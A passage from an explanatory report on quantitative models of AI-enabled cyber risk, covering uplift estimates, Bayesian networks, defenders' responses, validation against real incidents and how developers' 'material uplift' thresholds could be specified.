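The $102 million figure is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million figure is the peak of a lopsided distribution, so their similarity doesn't show that the AI of 2025 made no difference. The two methods can give very different results. For the attack's chance of success, multiplying the most likely values for the nine technical steps gives 11%, or 3.7% if the victim's decision to pay counts as a step, but the most likely overall value in the simulation was 1.6%.

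Expected harm is an average, so rare, very large losses raise it. If the simulated results roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the two ranges imply averages of about $450 million and $780 million. The ratio between the rows is probably more reliable than either amount, because many of the same uncertainties affect both amounts. Murray and colleagues recommend using their results for relative comparisons, but not yet for decisions that depend on the exact numbers.

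Even the relative results can mislead. With the AI of October 2025, average harm rose in seven scenarios but fell in two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could get in the attackers' way, but part of the fall comes from the shape of their estimates. The simulation calculates the average for quantities such as damage as

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

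Suppose the damage estimate without AI has a best guess of 2, a lowest value of 1 and a highest of 20. Its average is about 4.8. If a simulated expert estimating the damage with AI keeps the best guess and lowest value but lowers the highest to 5, the average drops to 2.3. AI then appears to halve the damage, although the best guess hasn't changed.

### Bayesian networks for thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to estimate how likely it is that an AI model has crossed a risk threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Murray and colleagues use a simple version for their attack steps. Jackson and colleagues want larger networks that also include defences, and they want analysts to update them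 as evidence arrives.

They outline a network for phishing but don't fill in its probabilities. A small invented version shows how one would work. They cite a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of people clicked on links in automated AI phishing messages, compared with 12% for ordinary ones. If AI writes half of all phishing messages, the overall click rate is

0.5 × 54% + 0.5 × 12% = 33%

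If new evidence raises the estimate of AI's share of messages to 80%, the predicted click rate rises to about 46%. The network can also be used to work from a click back to the message's likely author. If AI writes half the messages and someone clicks on one, the chance that AI wrote it is (0.5 × 54%) ÷ 33%, or 82%. Investigators could use the same reasoning to estimate whether AI contributed to a real break-in.

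A Bayesian network can combine trials, benchmarks, incident reports and expert opinion, and it makes its assumptions visible. But somebody has to supply a probability for each combination of causes. A node with four causes that can each be present or absent needs 16 probabilities, and most would be guesses.

### Guesses and dependent factors

Expert judgement can't fully make up for missing data on how benchmark scores relate to crime. In the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues tie the chance that a victim pays to Cybench, because some of its tasks involve cryptography, though they acknowledge that neither of their benchmarks suits ransom negotiations. The simulated experts put that chance at 34% with the AI of October 2025 and 30% with the more capable AI, but the difference is probably noise. Human experts also struggled. One gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, and another's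 estimate with AI was a third of the value without it.

Asking more experts for estimates won't correct a mistake they all make. It would be better to replace guesses with measurements one factor at a time, starting with the factor that most affects the total. In the example, a precise count of expert attacks would improve the estimate more than another trial with novices.

Treating related factors as independent can cause even larger errors. Suppose an analyst pools the novices and experts in the example before AI. Together they make 1,020 attempts and succeed 16 times, and the average damage a success would cause, taken across all attempts, is about $108,000. Multiplying gives

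16 × $108,000 ≈ $1.7 million

The true total is $30.1 million. The pooled estimate is 17 times too low because the people who succeed most often also cause the most damage. Calculating each tier separately avoids this error, as long as the people within each tier are fairly similar.

Steps within an attack depend on each other too. If each of three steps works against half of all companies, the chance that all three work is 12.5% when the steps are independent, but 50% when the same badly run companies are vulnerable to all of them. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed given that the previous one did. The experts still have to consider all the ways a technique might be used in one attack and combine their chances of success into a single probability.

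### New kinds of attacker

Uplift ratios don't work for attacks that didn't exist before AI. Murray and colleagues give the example of script kiddies attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. Without AI, there are no such attackers, and multiplying zero by any ratio still gives zero. Analysts have to estimate the new number directly, with no past cases to work from.

An agent that runs the whole attack raises a different problem. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) separates this "autonomy" risk from uplift, in which AI helps a human attacker. The number of skilled people no longer limits the number of attempts, so we could replace the first two factors with

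attempts = money spent on computing ÷ cost per attempt

The operator's skill may still affect the choice of target and what happens after the break-in.

The number of attackers also depends on how a developer releases its model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the added harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model the public can use through the developer's servers, lower for one restricted to trusted customers, and possibly higher for one anybody can download. These values are the researchers' assumptions.

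A single factor hides differences between tiers. If safeguards blocked 90% of the novices' added harm in the example but 20% of the experts', the total added harm would fall by only 21%, from $30.4 million to about $24 million. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access without safeguards, so their estimates are too high for any model with effective safeguards.

### Defenders' gains

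Murray and colleagues also leave out most of what defenders might do in response, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Their results are therefore more a warning of what could happen if defences don't improve than a forecast.

Defenders can reduce attackers' chance of success by finding and fixing flaws first. In the example, they would have to roughly halve both tiers' success rates to cancel the increase. Protecting only the novices' victims could save at most $0.5 million of the $60.5 million.

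For published flaws, much depends on whether users patch before attackers have an exploit:

days exposed = day the user patches − day the exploit is ready

Suppose attackers used to take 20 days to write an exploit and users took 30 days to patch, which left users exposed for ten days. If agents cut the attackers' time to five days, the exposure rises to 25 days. Users who patch on day 15 instead are again exposed for ten days. If half the users patch by day five and the rest still take 30 days, the first half are never exposed and the others are exposed for 25 days, an average of 12.5. Faster patching could therefore offset much of the average harm while leaving some organisations far worse off.

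AI can also slow patching, because it finds extra flaws and users then have more fixes to install. Until they install a fix, that fix may help attackers find the flaw.

Defenders could also limit the damage from attacks that succeed. In the ransomware scenario, the average successful attack costs a company about $815,000, made up of $165,000 in ransom and $650,000 in recovery costs. Better backups or AI-assisted repairs that halved recovery costs would cut the damage by about 40%, even if the same number of attacks succeeded.

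For a fair estimate, researchers would give attackers and defenders the same AI models and the same time to adopt them. They could test both sides on a cyber range in four cases: neither side has AI, only attackers have it, only defenders have it, and both have it. The difference between the results when both sides have AI and when neither does would be the net effect of AI on that network.

### Checking predictions against real attacks

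Numbers make a risk model easier to prove wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the method, points out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly harm estimates show no effect, reviewers can easily see the failure. A prediction that harm will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

In the ransomware scenario without AI, ten gangs collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaling this up to the estimated 3,000 people in the business gives $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimated for all ransom payments in 2024. This gives some support to the model's starting values, but it doesn't test the uplift from AI.

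Analysts could test the uplift estimates by writing down their predictions before the data arrive. In the invented example, AI raises successful attacks from 16 to 62 a year, with novices carrying out most of the additional attacks. It also doubles losses, almost entirely through attacks by experts. If incident counts nearly quadrupled but losses stayed flat, the estimate for novices could still be right, but the estimate for experts would look wrong unless defenders had offset the experts' gains.

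Other data can test a risk model's assumptions about how agents increase harm. If agents help less skilled attackers use published flaws, the fifth or tenth group to exploit a flaw should start sooner after the first. If agents help experts build exploits more cheaply, exploits of the same quality and expected life should get cheaper, or brokers should sell more of them. Each of these changes could have other causes, so the evidence is more convincing when several occur together.

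Small numbers and unstable data limit all these checks. If the underlying rate of expert successes stayed the same, a difference at least as large as six one year and 12 the next would still appear about 24% of the time. In a survey of ransomware victims by the security company Sophos, average recovery costs nearly halved between 2024 and 2025, and a change that large could hide a twofold effect of AI.

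An estimate as wide as $8.8 million to $1.75 billion is also hard to refute, because almost any plausible loss from ransomware against small companies falls within it. Analysts should therefore test risk models on data that wasn't used to build them, and compare how accurate and how narrow their forecasts are.

### What "material uplift" would have to specify

Many developers' safety frameworks require stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, but they often define that threshold vaguely. According to Jackson and colleagues, Amazon's cyber threshold refers to "material uplift", Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift" and Google's to "sufficient uplift". Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 without ever setting a threshold for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave all 12 developers it examined scores below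 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. By contrast, the US aviation regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours.

OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on important cyber tasks, but later versions dropped the figure. A general rule of "more than twofold" would flag the novices in the invented example, who add $0.4 million, but narrowly miss the experts, who add $30 million.

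The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure. That threshold is measurable in principle but very high. If an attack's costs were split among its stages in the average proportions from Google DeepMind's survey, making the four most expensive stages free would cut the total cost less than sixfold.

A threshold based on harm would start with a limit on added damage and work back to something that a trial can measure:

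largest acceptable rise in success rate = acceptable added harm ÷ (attempts × damage per success)

Suppose moderately skilled attackers make 10,000 attempts a year and each success causes $100,000 of damage. Each percentage-point rise in their success rate then adds $10 million of damage a year. If society will accept at most $200 million of added damage a year, "material uplift" means a rise of 20 percentage points. A full calculation would also count any extra attempts.

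The threshold would have to specify the attackers' skill, the targets and their defences, the time and money allowed, and the tools available to the comparison group. Amazon's wording covers the skill level and the comparison tools, but those tools keep improving. If each of five successive models makes attackers 1.5 times as effective as the one before, attackers end up 7.6 times as effective, even though no single model doubles their effectiveness. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the best tools available on a stated date, would capture the cumulative increase.

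Developers would also need a rule for uncertain results. A cautious rule would treat the threshold as crossed unless a trial's 95% range lay entirely below 20 points. If a model gave no uplift, a trial would need about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the model was below the threshold. A 95% chance would require about 160 per group, roughly twice the size of RAND's groups.

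Total crime figures couldn't replace such a trial. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. Under California's AI safety law, a single incident that causes more than $1 billion of damage counts as catastrophic. But $1 billion is only 0.2% of the estimated yearly total, far too little to detect in the worldwide figures.
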